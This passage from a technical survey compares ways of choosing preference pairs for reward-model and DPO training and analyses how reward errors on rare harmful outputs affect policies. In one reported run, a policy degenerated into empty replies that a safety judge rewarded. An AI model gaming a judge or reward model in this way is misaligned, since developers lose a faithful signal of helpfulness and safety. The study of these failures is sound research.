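The pair with the largest ratio on the right decides how many comparisons the designer needs. The best design therefore spreads its comparisons so as to minimise

max over pairs of √(zᵀM⁻¹z) / |θ · z|

G-optimal design minimises the same expression without the denominator. In the example, the half-width divided by the gap is 0.67 for the first pair and 2.5 for the second, so reducing uncertainty about the second pair takes priority.

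The true gaps are unknown, so Zhao and Jun estimate them in rounds. After a G-optimal warm-up, they set a threshold that halves each round and drop every pair whose estimated gap exceeds it. They use the later rounds to reduce uncertainty about the pairs that remain. Their error bound holds only for pairs chosen without regard to the answers, so they collect fresh labels for all the pairs selected in those rounds, an expense few developers would want, and fit the final model to the fresh labels alone.

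Their practical version is a greedy rule that subtracts the gap instead of dividing by it. Each pair's score is the half-width of its interval minus the size of its estimated gap. This is how far the interval must shrink to exclude zero. The two pairs above score −1 and 0.6. Zhao and Jun analyse a case with d separate features in which all the gaps are 1 except for a single small gap ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the G-optimal shortcut needs d/ε² comparisons and the greedy rule needs d + 1/ε². With 100 features and a smallest gap of 0.1, the shortcut needs 10,000 comparisons and the greedy rule 200, because the shortcut keeps querying all 100 features until the hardest one is settled.

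The theory assumes that no gap is exactly zero. If two replies are equally good, the interval for their gap shrinks but keeps containing zero, so once the other pairs are settled, the greedy rule will use the rest of the budget comparing those two replies. A developer could avoid this by choosing a gap too small to matter, such as 0.1, and dropping a pair once its interval shows that the gap is smaller.

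Zhao and Jun's formula compares a pair's half-width with its gap, so it doesn't always favour the nearest tie, although they describe near-ties as the most ambiguous pairs and therefore the informative ones to query. Suppose a pair's feature difference points in the same direction as the second pair's but is twice as long. Its gap is 0.8 and its half-width is 2, so the ratio is again 2.5, but an answer about it carries about 3.6 times as much information about that direction. The best way to settle a near-tie may therefore be to ask about a different pair with a larger difference in the same direction.

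### Ranking and estimation call for different pairs

Zhao and Jun advise concentrating on near-ties, while Shen and colleagues advise seeking moderate gaps. This apparent conflict comes mostly from their different aims, since Shen and colleagues want precise weights and Zhao and Jun want the right winner for every pair.

Suppose that only two kinds of pair are available. Pairs of the first kind differ in one feature and have a gap of 1.5, and pairs of the second kind differ in another feature and have a gap of 0.2. An answer gives 0.149 units of information about the first gap or 0.248 units about the second. The criteria divide the comparisons as follows:

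| Criterion | Share for the gap of 1.5 | Share for the gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | 50% | 50% |
| G-optimal, for the variance of the gap | 62% | 38% |
| Zhao and Jun's ratio | 3% | 97% |

With 1,000 comparisons, the D-optimal design estimates the larger gap with a standard error of 0.12 and the smaller gap with one of 0.09. That leaves about a 1.3 per cent chance of getting the smaller gap's sign wrong. Zhao and Jun's design reduces this chance to 0.1 per cent but raises the larger gap's standard error to 0.48.

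Which is better depends on how developers will use the reward model. If it only has to pick the better of two replies, the extra error in the larger gap is harmless. If it trains a policy with β = 1, an error of 0.48 multiplies the odds between the two outputs by about 1.6, while confusing two replies that differ by 0.2 costs very little. (Neither aim weighs an error by its effect on the final policy, which would need a different criterion.)

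The contrast is weaker in practice. With hundreds of shared features, most questions give information about both large and small gaps. At the start of training, when every interval is wide and every estimated gap is small, Zhao and Jun's greedy rule mostly picks wide intervals, much as the G-optimal shortcut does.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

All these criteria depend on an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, which is infeasible to calculate exactly for a large network. A covariance matrix for a million weights would have a trillion entries.

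One approximation that needs little compute is to calculate the uncertainty only for the last layer. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) do this with a Laplace approximation in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*. They train the reward model as usual, measure how sharply the training loss curves around the solution, and use the inverse of that curvature as the covariance. Their last layer has about 512 weights, so the matrix is small. To form a query, they draw one plausible set of weights and take the output that scores best under it. They then choose a second output using a mix of two scores, one for how strong it is and one for how uncertain its comparison with the first output is. The queries therefore serve to find good outputs as much as to learn the reward function.

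PreferenceEKF, Zhou and Biyik's method, covers all the layers but lets them vary in only a limited number of ways, because a network with thousands of weights usually needs far fewer independent adjustments to learn a task. Zhou and Biyik first train the reward model briefly on eight labelled pairs and record its weights along the way. From 200 of these records they extract the 200 main directions in which the weights moved. They then write all the weights as the trained values plus a combination of these directions, which leaves only 200 unknown numbers, with a covariance matrix of 40,000 entries.

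An extended Kalman filter updates the 200 numbers after each answer. Engineers use such filters to follow a moving object from noisy measurements, and here the reward model's parameters take the object's place. The filter keeps a mean and a covariance matrix Σ. For each new pair it does the following:

1. It adds a little variance to Σ, so that old answers don't fix the parameters for good.
2. It predicts the chance p that A wins, and calculates h, the rate at which p changes with each parameter. This is p(1−p) times the difference between the two outputs' reward gradients.
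3. It computes the gain K = Σhᵀ / (hΣhᵀ + V), where V is the assumed noise in an answer.
4. It moves the mean by K(y − p), where y is 1 if A won and 0 otherwise, and reduces Σ by KhΣ.

The designer can then draw as many reward models as needed from the updated distribution and compute the information gain for every candidate pair. The filter uses each answer once, so it never has to retrain on old data.

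The drawback is that Zhou and Biyik set the noise variance V to 0.07 for every pair, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model the variance of an answer is p(1−p). To see the effect, suppose there is only one unknown gap, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and A wins. With the Bradley–Terry value of 0.25 for V, the mean rises to 1 and the variance falls to 2. With 0.07, the mean rises to 1.56 and the variance falls to 0.88, as if three or four annotators had answered instead of one.

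For lopsided pairs, the filter makes the opposite error and updates too little. Suppose the mean is 6, the variance is again 4, and the annotator contradicts the prediction. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the most probable gap would fall to about 2.3. The filter lowers it only to about 5.9, because h is tiny when p is close to 1. Some caution about surprising labels is sensible, since between 5 and 15 per cent of the simulated labels in these experiments were mistaken. But if the reward model has confidently overrated a dangerous reply, a filter like this would barely change the estimate when an annotator prefers the other reply.

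Zhou and Biyik report that performance was sensitive to all the noise settings. With too much initial variance and too little answer noise, the model improved for a few queries and then got steadily worse. In the opposite case, it hardly learned. The filter also assumes a single bell-shaped distribution, which suits one annotator's preferences better than those of a divided group. Zhou and Biyik tested it on small networks for simulated control tasks and leave open whether it would work for reward models the size of a language model.

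### When the uncertainty is wrong

If every half-width is too small by the same factor, the order of pairs under the G-optimal shortcut or p(1−p)v doesn't change. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule is more sensitive to this error because it compares widths with gaps. If the half-widths of 2 and 1 in the earlier example should have been 6 and 3, the correct scores are 3 and 2.6, and the rule should have picked the first pair.

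Uneven errors are worse because they distort every criterion. A direction that the model wrongly treats as settled has a small v, so it scores low under D-optimal and G-optimal design. Its interval seems to exclude zero, so Zhao and Jun's rule also skips it. Models drawn from the distribution all agree on it, so disagreement and information gain are close to zero. Since no query then tests that direction, no new answer corrects the mistake. Zhou and Biyik found that pairs chosen with dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network, were no better than random ones.

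The worst case is a distinction that the features leave out. Suppose two replies with the same embedding recommend a medicine, one at the correct dose and the other at ten times that dose. Then z is zero, so v is zero however the designer estimates the covariance. Information gain, D-optimal design and G-optimal design all give the pair the lowest possible score, while volume removal gives it the highest, as it does for identical replies. An annotator would see the difference at once, but a reward model with these features couldn't learn from the answer unless training also changed the embedding.

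## Tests of selected pairs against random pairs

These criteria all depend on estimates that may be wrong, so only experiments can show whether they save labels. Shen and colleagues, Zhao and Jun, and Zhou and Biyik each tested their own methods. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method based on other researchers' work and found little benefit. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) compared two ways of choosing pairs while studying how well one policy can serve different groups of users.

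| Study | What the researchers trained | Source of labels | Budget | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Small reward models for replies from three language models (2 to 8 billion parameters) | Existing reward models | Batches of 125 to 1,000 | 5 |
| Zhao and Jun | A linear reward model on fixed features from Gemma 2 | Recorded human choices | Batches of 50 | 50 |
| Oh and colleagues | Four language models (1.7 to 7 billion parameters) | Reward models and the GPT-5 family | 625 training steps | 3 |
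| Zhou and Biyik | Small reward networks for 12 simulated control tasks | Mostly simulated | 60 queries | 12 |
| Brodkey and colleagues | Policies that choose among four coffees or six written answers | Simulated from ratings | One comparison per respondent | 100 data splits, 50 runs each |

In these studies, people never answered queries that a selection method had just chosen. When researchers used human judgements, they looked up choices or ratings that others had collected earlier.

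### Gains for reward models

Shen and colleagues tested each reward model on 2,000 new prompts, with 500 replies to each prompt. They used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely the model's ranking matched the true order of the replies, and they also measured how good its top-ranked reply was. They took the true order from the kind of existing reward model that had also labelled the training pairs.

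D-optimal selection, with or without information from earlier batches, beat the other methods on both helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, and its results varied less between runs. It did best with small batches and frequent retraining. Allowing comparisons between replies to different prompts usually improved every method. Shen and colleagues report learning curves but don't convert them into a percentage of labels saved. They name seven selection rules but count eight methods, so the eighth is presumably random choice.

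Zhao and Jun tested their greedy rule, which favours pairs whose winner is still in doubt, on Anthropic HH, a public dataset of human choices between replies. Pairs chosen by this rule gave more accurate predictions of held-out choices than pairs chosen at random or by any of four other rules. D-optimal selection did well at first and then fell behind. Picking the pairs closest to a tie started slowly but almost caught up with the greedy rule.

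Zhao and Jun say D-optimal selection is weaker later on because it does not use the labels it collects. But their formula for it includes p(1−p) from the current fit, which depends on those labels. If they left that factor out of the version they ran, they tested a weaker method than the one Shen and colleagues recommend.

Zhao and Jun also had each reward model pick the best of eight replies to 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the picks. The greedy rule beat all five alternatives at three label budgets, although some confidence intervals included zero. They report each improvement as a percentage of the rival rule's gain over random picks. If random picks average 1.0 and the rival's picks average 1.5, an average of 1.55 counts as a 10 per cent improvement. A small difference can therefore produce a large percentage when the rival gained little.

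The slower method, the one with theoretical guarantees, beat the same five rules on synthetic data, but the pool of pairs favored it. The pool contained 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, and the feature differences of the hard pairs were only 0.15 times as long as those of the easy pairs. Rules that select pairs with wide intervals tend not to choose such hard pairs.

### A negative result for online DPO

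Oh and colleagues trained language models using online DPO, whereas Shen and colleagues and Zhao and Jun trained reward models. At each step the current policy generates several replies to each prompt, a judge compares some of them, and DPO updates the policy. The prompts came from the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of Anthropic HH and from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, with 10,000 examples from each.

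The judges included DeBERTa (a weak reward model), Skywork (a strong one), Beaver (which specialises in safety) and three sizes of GPT-5. Oh and colleagues measured how often the judge preferred the trained policy's reply to the starting model's, and how much the policy's accuracy changed on seven standard benchmarks.

Across 27 combinations of data, model and judge, random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. These six combinations show how far the results diverged:

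| Data, model and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.35 | −0.39 |
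| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-1.7B, Skywork | 42.6% | 61.5% | −9.44 | −9.50 |

Active selection did not improve the 7-billion-parameter model when GPT-5 was the judge, since a win rate of 50 per cent means no change.

The large drops in benchmark accuracy come from runs in which the model collapsed. In one example, Gemma-2B trained with Beaver wrote shorter and shorter replies until, by step 500, all 16 sampled replies were empty. By then its win rate had risen above 70 per cent. A safety judge may have preferred the empty replies because they contained nothing harmful.

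Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may make training more stable in fragile settings, citing the two Gemma-2B rows, but the evidence is weak. Random pairs led to an average loss of more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations, and active selection did so in three. On UltraFeedback, each method did so in three. Most of these average losses have standard deviations well above the losses themselves, which is what we would see if one run in three lost nearly 30 points and the other two were unharmed. A single bad run can therefore determine which method looks safer.

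Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of querying and updating, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. If the GPU costs $4 an hour, the extra time costs about 19 cents per cycle, which is far more than a model judge's label at about a cent but much less than a human label at $1.30. Active selection doesn't always add this much time. On their much smaller networks, Zhou and Biyik needed 12.1 minutes for a full run with active selection and 9.9 minutes with random queries.

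Oh and colleagues tested only one active method. It first picks the prompts where the policy's replies have the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, which DPO computes from the policy's own probabilities.

Neither stage resembles D-optimal or near-tie selection. Entropy measures how varied the policy's replies are, not uncertainty about which reply people prefer. A request for a poem has many possible answers even if the model can predict exactly what kind of poem people like. The formula also adds up the surprisal of every word without dividing by length, so it favours prompts that call for long replies.

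Picking pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward is almost the opposite of picking near-ties, and if the implicit rewards are right, the answers are nearly certain beforehand. Shen and colleagues tested this rule under the name maximum difference, and D-optimal selection beat it. The rule has one potential safety benefit, since checking pairs on which the model is confident could expose a reply that the model has badly overrated. Oh and colleagues didn't measure whether the rule exposed such replies.

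### Control tasks and groups of users

Zhou and Biyik tested the choice of queries separately from the way the reward model learns. They ran PreferenceEKF and four other methods for tracking uncertainty, each with random queries and with queries chosen by information gain. Their score is higher when the model fits held-out comparisons well, especially early in the 60 queries.

| Way of tracking uncertainty | Gain from active selection | p-value |
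|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the last layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Selecting queries helped the ensemble most, with a gain of 0.12 over random queries, but the choice of learner mattered more. Switching from the ensemble to PreferenceEKF would have gained about 0.16 even with random queries. The selection criterion also mattered, because active selection no longer helped the two best learners when Zhou and Biyik chose queries by disagreement or by how unpredictable the answer was.

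Active selection also failed when Zhou and Biyik repeated the test with crowdworkers' recorded choices. No method did better with it than with random queries. They suggest this happened because the crowdworkers disagreed with one another, which none of the methods allows for.

Brodkey and colleagues studied disagreement between users directly. They compared uniformly random pairs with an active rule that draws one output from the current policy and the other at random from the rest. The active rule produces more queries about outputs that users are likely to receive, and it uses no estimate of uncertainty.

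The measure, distortion, is the average benefit a group would get from the best single policy for that group, divided by the benefit it gets from the learned policy. A value of 1 means the learned policy does as well as the best one. The first experiment used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The second used ratings of six answers to a science question by 1,497 artificial respondents, created by having the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 play different personas.

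Active selection lowered distortion for the worst-off group from 1.091 to 1.080 with the coffees and from 1.099 to 1.070 with the answers. That group's benefit rose from roughly 92 to 93 per cent of its benchmark with the coffees, and from 91 to 93.5 per cent with the answers. Both gains are statistically clear but small. Giving different groups different policies, instead of one for everybody, lowered distortion by 0.20 and 0.30 respectively.

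The saving in labels looks more impressive, since active selection on the written answers needed 674 comparisons, about half the training set, to match what random pairs achieved with all of it. On the coffee data, active selection had no consistent advantage early on. The active and random versions also scale their updates differently, so the choice of pairs may not account for the whole gain. In theory, the advantage should grow with the number of outputs. For m outputs, the error bound for random pairs requires m/2 times as many comparisons as the bound for active selection, which is twice as many for four coffees and 50 times as many for 100 replies. Nobody has tested this prediction with 100 replies.

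### Why the results conflict

Oh and colleagues suggest that a policy's own replies are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to work well. Such a pool limits how much selection can add. If half the pairs have a reward gap of 0 and half have a gap of 2, asking only about the pairs with a gap of 0 gives 1.4 times as much information per answer as asking at random. If a tenth of the pairs have a gap of 0 and the rest have a gap of 4, it gives about six times as much.

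But Oh and colleagues never tested their explanation by changing the pool, and Shen and colleagues found gains in a pool that language models had also written. A diverse pool could explain why random pairs did as well as selected pairs, but not why selected pairs did 19 points worse with GPT-5-mini as the judge, so the selection rule itself is probably part of the problem.

Poor uncertainty estimates explain some failures, most obviously dropout's, but not all of them. PreferenceEKF gained almost nothing from selection, even though its predictions were among the best calibrated in a check on one task. Selection can also add less to a method that already learns well from 60 random queries.

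Recorded labels probably make near-tie selection look less useful than it is. Anthropic HH has one answer per pair, so a method can't settle a close pair by asking several people. For a reward gap of 0.2, even a perfect reward model would agree with the recorded answer only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Zhao and Jun still found a gain. Their 50 runs use different splits of the same recorded answers, so they don't show that the result would hold for other annotators.

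The use of models as judges doesn't explain why selected pairs beat random pairs in some tests and not in others. With reward models as annotators, Shen and colleagues found gains from selection, but Oh and colleagues mostly didn't. Recorded human choices favoured selection in Zhao and Jun's test but not in Zhou and Biyik's. Model judges make it harder, though, to know how either result would carry over to people, who tire, disagree and misread.

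Weak baselines are a more serious concern. The ensemble's gain of 0.12 is weaker support for active selection than it first appears, because Zhou and Biyik also ran a better learner on random queries. Oh and colleagues' study has the opposite problem, because it compared random pairs with a selection rule that had already done poorly elsewhere.

The studies also measure different things, which may matter most. A better reward model need not produce a better policy. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on their reward models, the policies performed about equally well, even though some reward models fitted the comparisons much better than others. Selection most clearly improved how well reward models rank replies or pick the best one, while its clearest failure was in the policies that Oh and colleagues trained.

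### When selection is worth trying

Selection has the best record when a developer trains a small reward model on good fixed features, has few labels and can retrain often. It makes more economic sense when people supply the labels, because computing costs little compared with human labeling. It should also help more when most pairs in the pool have obvious answers. Much less evidence supports using it to train a large language model directly on a model judge's answers.

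Before committing the whole budget, a developer can test whether selection helps by splitting the first few thousand labels evenly between random and selected pairs and training a separate reward model on each half. The test pairs must be random, because selected pairs would bias the comparison towards the model trained on selected pairs. If the two models disagree on 15 per cent of test pairs, about 1,500 pairs are enough to detect a difference of two percentage points in accuracy. The developer can also use the random half to check whether selection has stretched the reward scale.

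### What average scores leave out

Like the published tests, that check would still provide almost no information about rare failures. If, as in the earlier example, one output in 10,000 is dangerous, the 8,000 replies in Zhao and Jun's best-of-eight test would contain fewer than one dangerous reply on average. Shen and colleagues' million test replies would contain about 100, spread over roughly 5 per cent of the prompts.

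A reward model could order every reply correctly except for ranking the dangerous one first among the 500 instead of last. Its rank correlation for that prompt would fall only from 1 to 0.988, and its average over all prompts would fall by 0.0006. The reward of the top-ranked reply is a more sensitive measure, because this model would pick the dangerous reply every time one appeared. But if dangerous replies score ten units below the best ones, those picks lower the average by 0.5, and the same drop could come from every pick being slightly worse. The drop also appears only if the reward model that supplies the true scores gives dangerous replies low scores.

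Win rates are even less sensitive. A policy that gives a dangerous reply to one prompt in 10,000 can lose at most 0.01 percentage points of its win rate that way, while the win rate varied by about 0.1 points between runs even in the most stable of Oh and colleagues' settings. Worst-group distortion measures the worst-served group instead of the average user, but it still averages over outputs within each group, so a very harmful output that the policy almost never produces barely affects it.

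## Choosing pairs by the consequences of reward errors

A reward error does harm only by changing what the policy produces, so errors of the same size can do very different amounts of harm. In the earlier example of four replies, the best policy with β = 1 mostly produces A or B and seldom C or D. If the reward model overrates A by 0.5, the trained policy loses 0.029 on the training objective (expected reward minus the β-weighted penalty). Overrating C by 0.5 lowers the objective by 0.0017, about a seventeenth as much.

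For small errors, the loss is approximately

Var(e) / 2β

where e is the error in an output's reward and the variance is over the outputs of the best policy. Errors on outputs that the best policy seldom produces therefore add little to the loss.

The harm from reward errors rises steeply towards the top of the reward scale. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that the reference policy's outputs have true rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the reward model assigns the right set of scores but gives some to the wrong outputs. By their formula, with β = 0.1, reversing the order of the best tenth of outputs lowers the expected reward from 0.900 to 0.890. The reduction from reversing the worst tenth is about 8,100 times smaller. An error's place on the scale depends on the score the output receives, so a dangerous reply that the reward model scores among the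 best is an error at the top.

Zhang and colleagues also tested which pairs are worth studying. They had a language model write grading rubrics from pairs of replies and trained policies on the rubrics. Policies trained on rubrics written from a strong model's replies beat a fixed opponent 36.8 per cent of the time, compared with 33.5 per cent when the replies came from a weaker model.

### A criterion based on the final policy

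In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) choose pairs to minimise the loss on the training objective. The developer generates a pool of replies for each prompt, and a design D assigns a probability to every pair of replies to the same prompt. The developer then draws n pairs from D, has annotators label them, and trains the policy with DPO.

Suppose training misses the best policy's parameters by Δ. Near the best policy, the loss is about

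(β/2) · ΔᵀIΔ

where I is the policy's Fisher information matrix. It measures how much the policy's output probabilities change when the parameters move in each direction. For a log-linear policy, it is the covariance of the features of the policy's own outputs, averaged over prompts.

The labels determine how large Δ is likely to be. Let g be the rate at which a pair's predicted reward gap changes with each parameter. For a log-linear policy, g is β times the feature difference z. The matrix Σ_D is the average of ggᵀ over the pairs that the design selects, so it measures how thoroughly the comparisons cover each direction. After n answers, the covariance of Δ is roughly proportional to Σ_D†/n, where † denotes an inverse that leaves out directions no comparison could determine. Combining the two results gives an expected loss proportional to

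tr(I Σ_D†) / n

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The best design minimises the trace. Han and colleagues prove an upper bound of this form for DPO and a matching lower bound for every method of estimation, up to constant factors.

For log-linear policies, the trace is proportional to the average variance of the predicted reward gap between two outputs sampled from the policy for the same prompt. G-optimal design instead minimizes the variance for the pair where it is largest, even if the policy rarely produces that pair.

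I depends on the best policy, which nobody knows before labelling, so Han and colleagues calculate I from the reference policy instead. The penalty in the objective keeps the two policies fairly close, and they prove that the substitution worsens the result by at most a constant factor, which depends on the distance between the policies. Their Σ_D also leaves out the factor p(1−p). This does no harm before training, because the factor is then the same for every pair.

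Suppose half of the reference policy's replies contain an example and one in 1,000 contains dangerous instructions, and each query varies only one of these two features. The features' variances are 0.25 and about 0.001. The trace is smallest when each feature's share of the comparisons is proportional to the square root of its variance, which gives 94 per cent to examples and 6 per cent to danger, or about 600 of 10,000 comparisons. D-optimal design would assign 5,000 comparisons to danger, while 10,000 pairs drawn at random from the policy would include about 20 that differ in danger.

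### Tests of the criterion

Han and colleagues first simulated policies that fit their theory exactly. They compared their practical design with an ideal design based on the true best policy, with uniformly random pairs, and with pairs drawn from the reference policy. The practical design did almost as well as the ideal one. Uniform pairs needed more labels, and pairs drawn from the reference policy gave poor results that hardly improved with more data. In one of the two simulations, however, the true rewards differed little between outputs, so the best policy was close to the reference policy and substituting one for the other was unlikely to cause much error.

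They then trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews on the IMDb dataset, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. In the first task, they chose 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with two replies. In the second, they had 175 prompts with eight replies each and chose one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt. In both tasks, the selected pairs gave a better trade-off between reward and distance from the reference policy. The results are averaged over 30 independent runs for the first task and 80 for the second.

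The last experiment used the Anthropic HH dataset and the language model Pythia-2.8B. Han and colleagues selected 50% or 60% of the dataset's 160,800 labelled pairs for training, and GPT-4.1 judged the trained policies' replies to 500 test prompts at each of three sampling temperatures. Policies trained on the selected pairs had higher win rates in every case.

The baseline in these language-model experiments was the first pairs in the pool. For the film reviews, that amounts to a random choice, because the researchers sampled new prompts and replies in each run. But if the Anthropic HH file isn't shuffled, its first half could contain a different mix of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts from the whole, which alone could change the win rate. That dataset also has only one pair per prompt, so the experiment tested which prompts to include, not which replies to compare. The reference policy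 had already been trained on the preferred reply from all 160,800 pairs, including those that neither method selected. Han and colleagues didn't test D-optimal selection in any experiment, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from weighting by I.

Their method applies to the first round of labelling. For later rounds, *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) changes how the replies are generated. Some pairs consist of two ordinary replies from the current policy. In the others, one reply comes from a version of the policy that exaggerates what it has learned and the other from a version that partly reverses it. The chance of drawing a pair is then proportional to the chance that the policy produces both replies, divided by p(1−p). Lopsided pairs, whose answers carry little information, therefore appear more often, and the total information collected matches the policy's matrix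 I. Before any training, the two versions are identical, so the method reduces to ordinary sampling.

Feng and colleagues reduced the annotation and computation needed for iterative DPO by over 40 per cent in tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a reward model supplying the labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that a selection rule called DeltaQwen produced very good data for DPO but did much worse than random selection for training reward models, which suggests that policies and reward models need different data.

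### A harmful output in the tail

Han and colleagues' criterion relies on an approximation that holds near the best policy, but a rare harmful output can leave the trained policy far from the best one. Suppose one harmful output has a probability of 0.001 under the reference policy and a true reward of −10, every other output has a reward of 0, and β = 1. The best policy then produces the harmful output about once in 22 million replies. The table shows what happens if the reward model scores the harmful output too high.

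| Score given to the harmful output | Its probability after training | Expected reward lost | Loss on the objective | Approximation at the best policy | Approximation at the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.000002 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.000004 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 75% | 7.5 | 12.1 | 0.000007 | 0.16 |

Raising the score from 0 to 8 makes the error 1.8 times as large. The approximation depends on the square of the error, so it predicts about three times the loss. The true loss on the objective grows more than a thousandfold, because the policy's odds of producing the output rise exponentially with the output's score.

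In the example with two features, a designer who knew the best policy and followed the criterion would use only about four of 10,000 comparisons on danger. Basing the choice of comparisons on the reference policy is safer here, because that policy still produces the harmful output often enough for the criterion to give that output some weight.

Han and colleagues' formal guarantee covers such cases, but its constants grow exponentially with the range of the policy's log-probabilities, and in this example their formula gives a factor above 10¹⁵. One step of the proof also needs correcting, because it uses βI as the curvature of the loss at every policy, which is right only at the best one. For log-linear policies, a corrected formula still gives bounds of the same form.

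A score of +8 is unlikely to come from noisy answers, because annotators who compared this output with an alternative would almost always reject it. Such a score is more likely when nobody has compared an output like this and it shares features with good replies, such as detail and confidence. A designer could allow for this by averaging the exact loss over the reward functions that are still plausible. A 1 per cent chance that the reward model scores the harmful output at +8 would add 0.12 to the expected loss, 13 times as much as certainly scoring it at 0.

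Making an output rarer gives less protection than we might expect. With β = 1, an output with a probability of one in 1,000 becomes as likely as all the alternatives together once its score is 6.9 units above theirs. For an output with a probability of one in a million, the gap is 13.8 units.

Whether the penalty can control such errors depends on how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are light-tailed, so that very large ones are extremely rare, the best policies become arbitrarily good as the penalty is loosened. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high predicted reward while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models they measured seemed to have light tails. That is reassuring about outputs in general, but a reward model could still overrate one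 kind of harmful reply.

Later work confirms the danger in artificial cases. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes an experiment that stretched the highest rewards without changing the ranking. During training, the stretched reward kept rising, but a stronger evaluator's scores rose and then collapsed. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for light-tailed noise and leaves the heavy-tailed case to future work.

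### Reward errors that do little harm

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study which reward errors matter when training with policy gradient methods. These methods raise the probability of outputs that score above the policy's current average and lower the rest. An output that scores below the average generally doesn't gain probability, so how far below it scores usually matters little. Some errors help. If a mediocre output is much more common than the best one, the policy can settle on the mediocre output for a long time, and underrating it prevents this.

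Shang and colleagues use this to refine ranking accuracy, the share of test pairs that a reward model orders correctly. Their harm-aware ranking accuracy counts a wrongly ordered pair as a mistake only if the worse output scores at least as high as the policy's average. Suppose the average is 1.0, and the reward model scores the better output 0.2 and the worse one 0.6. This is a mistake under ordinary accuracy but not under the harm-aware version, because neither output would gain probability. If the worse output scored 1.4, it would be a mistake under both.

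They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy was usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward models would improve the policy most. But its correlation with policy improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to outputs the policy is likely to produce didn't consistently help.

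An error that is harmless on average can still be dangerous. In the tail example, suppose the reward model scores the harmful output at −1 instead of −10 and places it above a dull reply that it scores at −2. The policy's average score is about 0, so harm-aware accuracy does not penalize the mistake. But the fully trained policy would produce the harmful output about 370 times in a million, 8,100 times as often as it would with the correct score.

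Shang and colleagues also classify errors on improbable outputs as harmless. The table above differs because it describes a policy that has finished training, by which time an overrated output may have become common. Shang and colleagues show that, for a limited period of training, a policy trained on the wrong rewards stays close to one trained on the right rewards. To keep the two within one percentage point for one unit of training time, their bound requires the affected outputs to have a total starting probability below about one in two million. For two units, the limit is about one in 49 billion. Both figures assume features of length one and the largest possible reward error.

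### Best-of-N pairs and the replies in between

Developers often build comparison data by generating N replies to a prompt, having a judge pick the best, and pairing it with either the worst or a random one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what a reward model learns from such pairs. Its main formulas assume a judge who always picks the best reply and a rejected reply drawn independently from the same source.

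Let F be the fraction of generated replies that are no better than a given reply. With many possible replies, the gap that the reward model learns between a better reply and a worse one is approximately

(N − 1) · log(F_better / F_worse)

The learned gap between two replies grows with the share of replies that fall between them in quality, which Pukdee and colleagues call the between-mass. Suppose the worst 5 per cent of replies are harmful, the next 15 per cent are mediocre and the rest are acceptable. With N = 4, the learned gap between the best harmful reply and the worst acceptable one is 3 · log(0.20/0.05), or 4.2. If 40 per cent of replies are mediocre instead, the gap is 6.6. If no replies are mediocre, the gap is close to zero, and a small estimation error can reverse the order of the two replies.

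For safety data, they therefore recommend generating plenty of mediocre replies, which are flawed but not obviously dangerous. They tested this advice on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with harmlessness labels, by varying how common replies of different quality were. Adding low-scoring replies improved accuracy most, while adding high-scoring replies reduced it substantially. However, low-scoring replies may include harmful ones as well as mediocre ones, so the gain could come partly from training the reward model on more harmful replies.

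The formula depends only on the order of the replies, so a harmful reply gets the same learned score whether its true reward is −3 or −10, as long as its rank stays the same. Data like this can teach a reward model to put harmful replies last without teaching it how much worse they are.

A larger N widens every gap, but it also concentrates the comparisons on the best replies and leaves the middle of the range poorly connected. In a simulation with 131,072 training pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8, but with few pairs, a larger N did better. On real prompts from UltraFeedback, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2.

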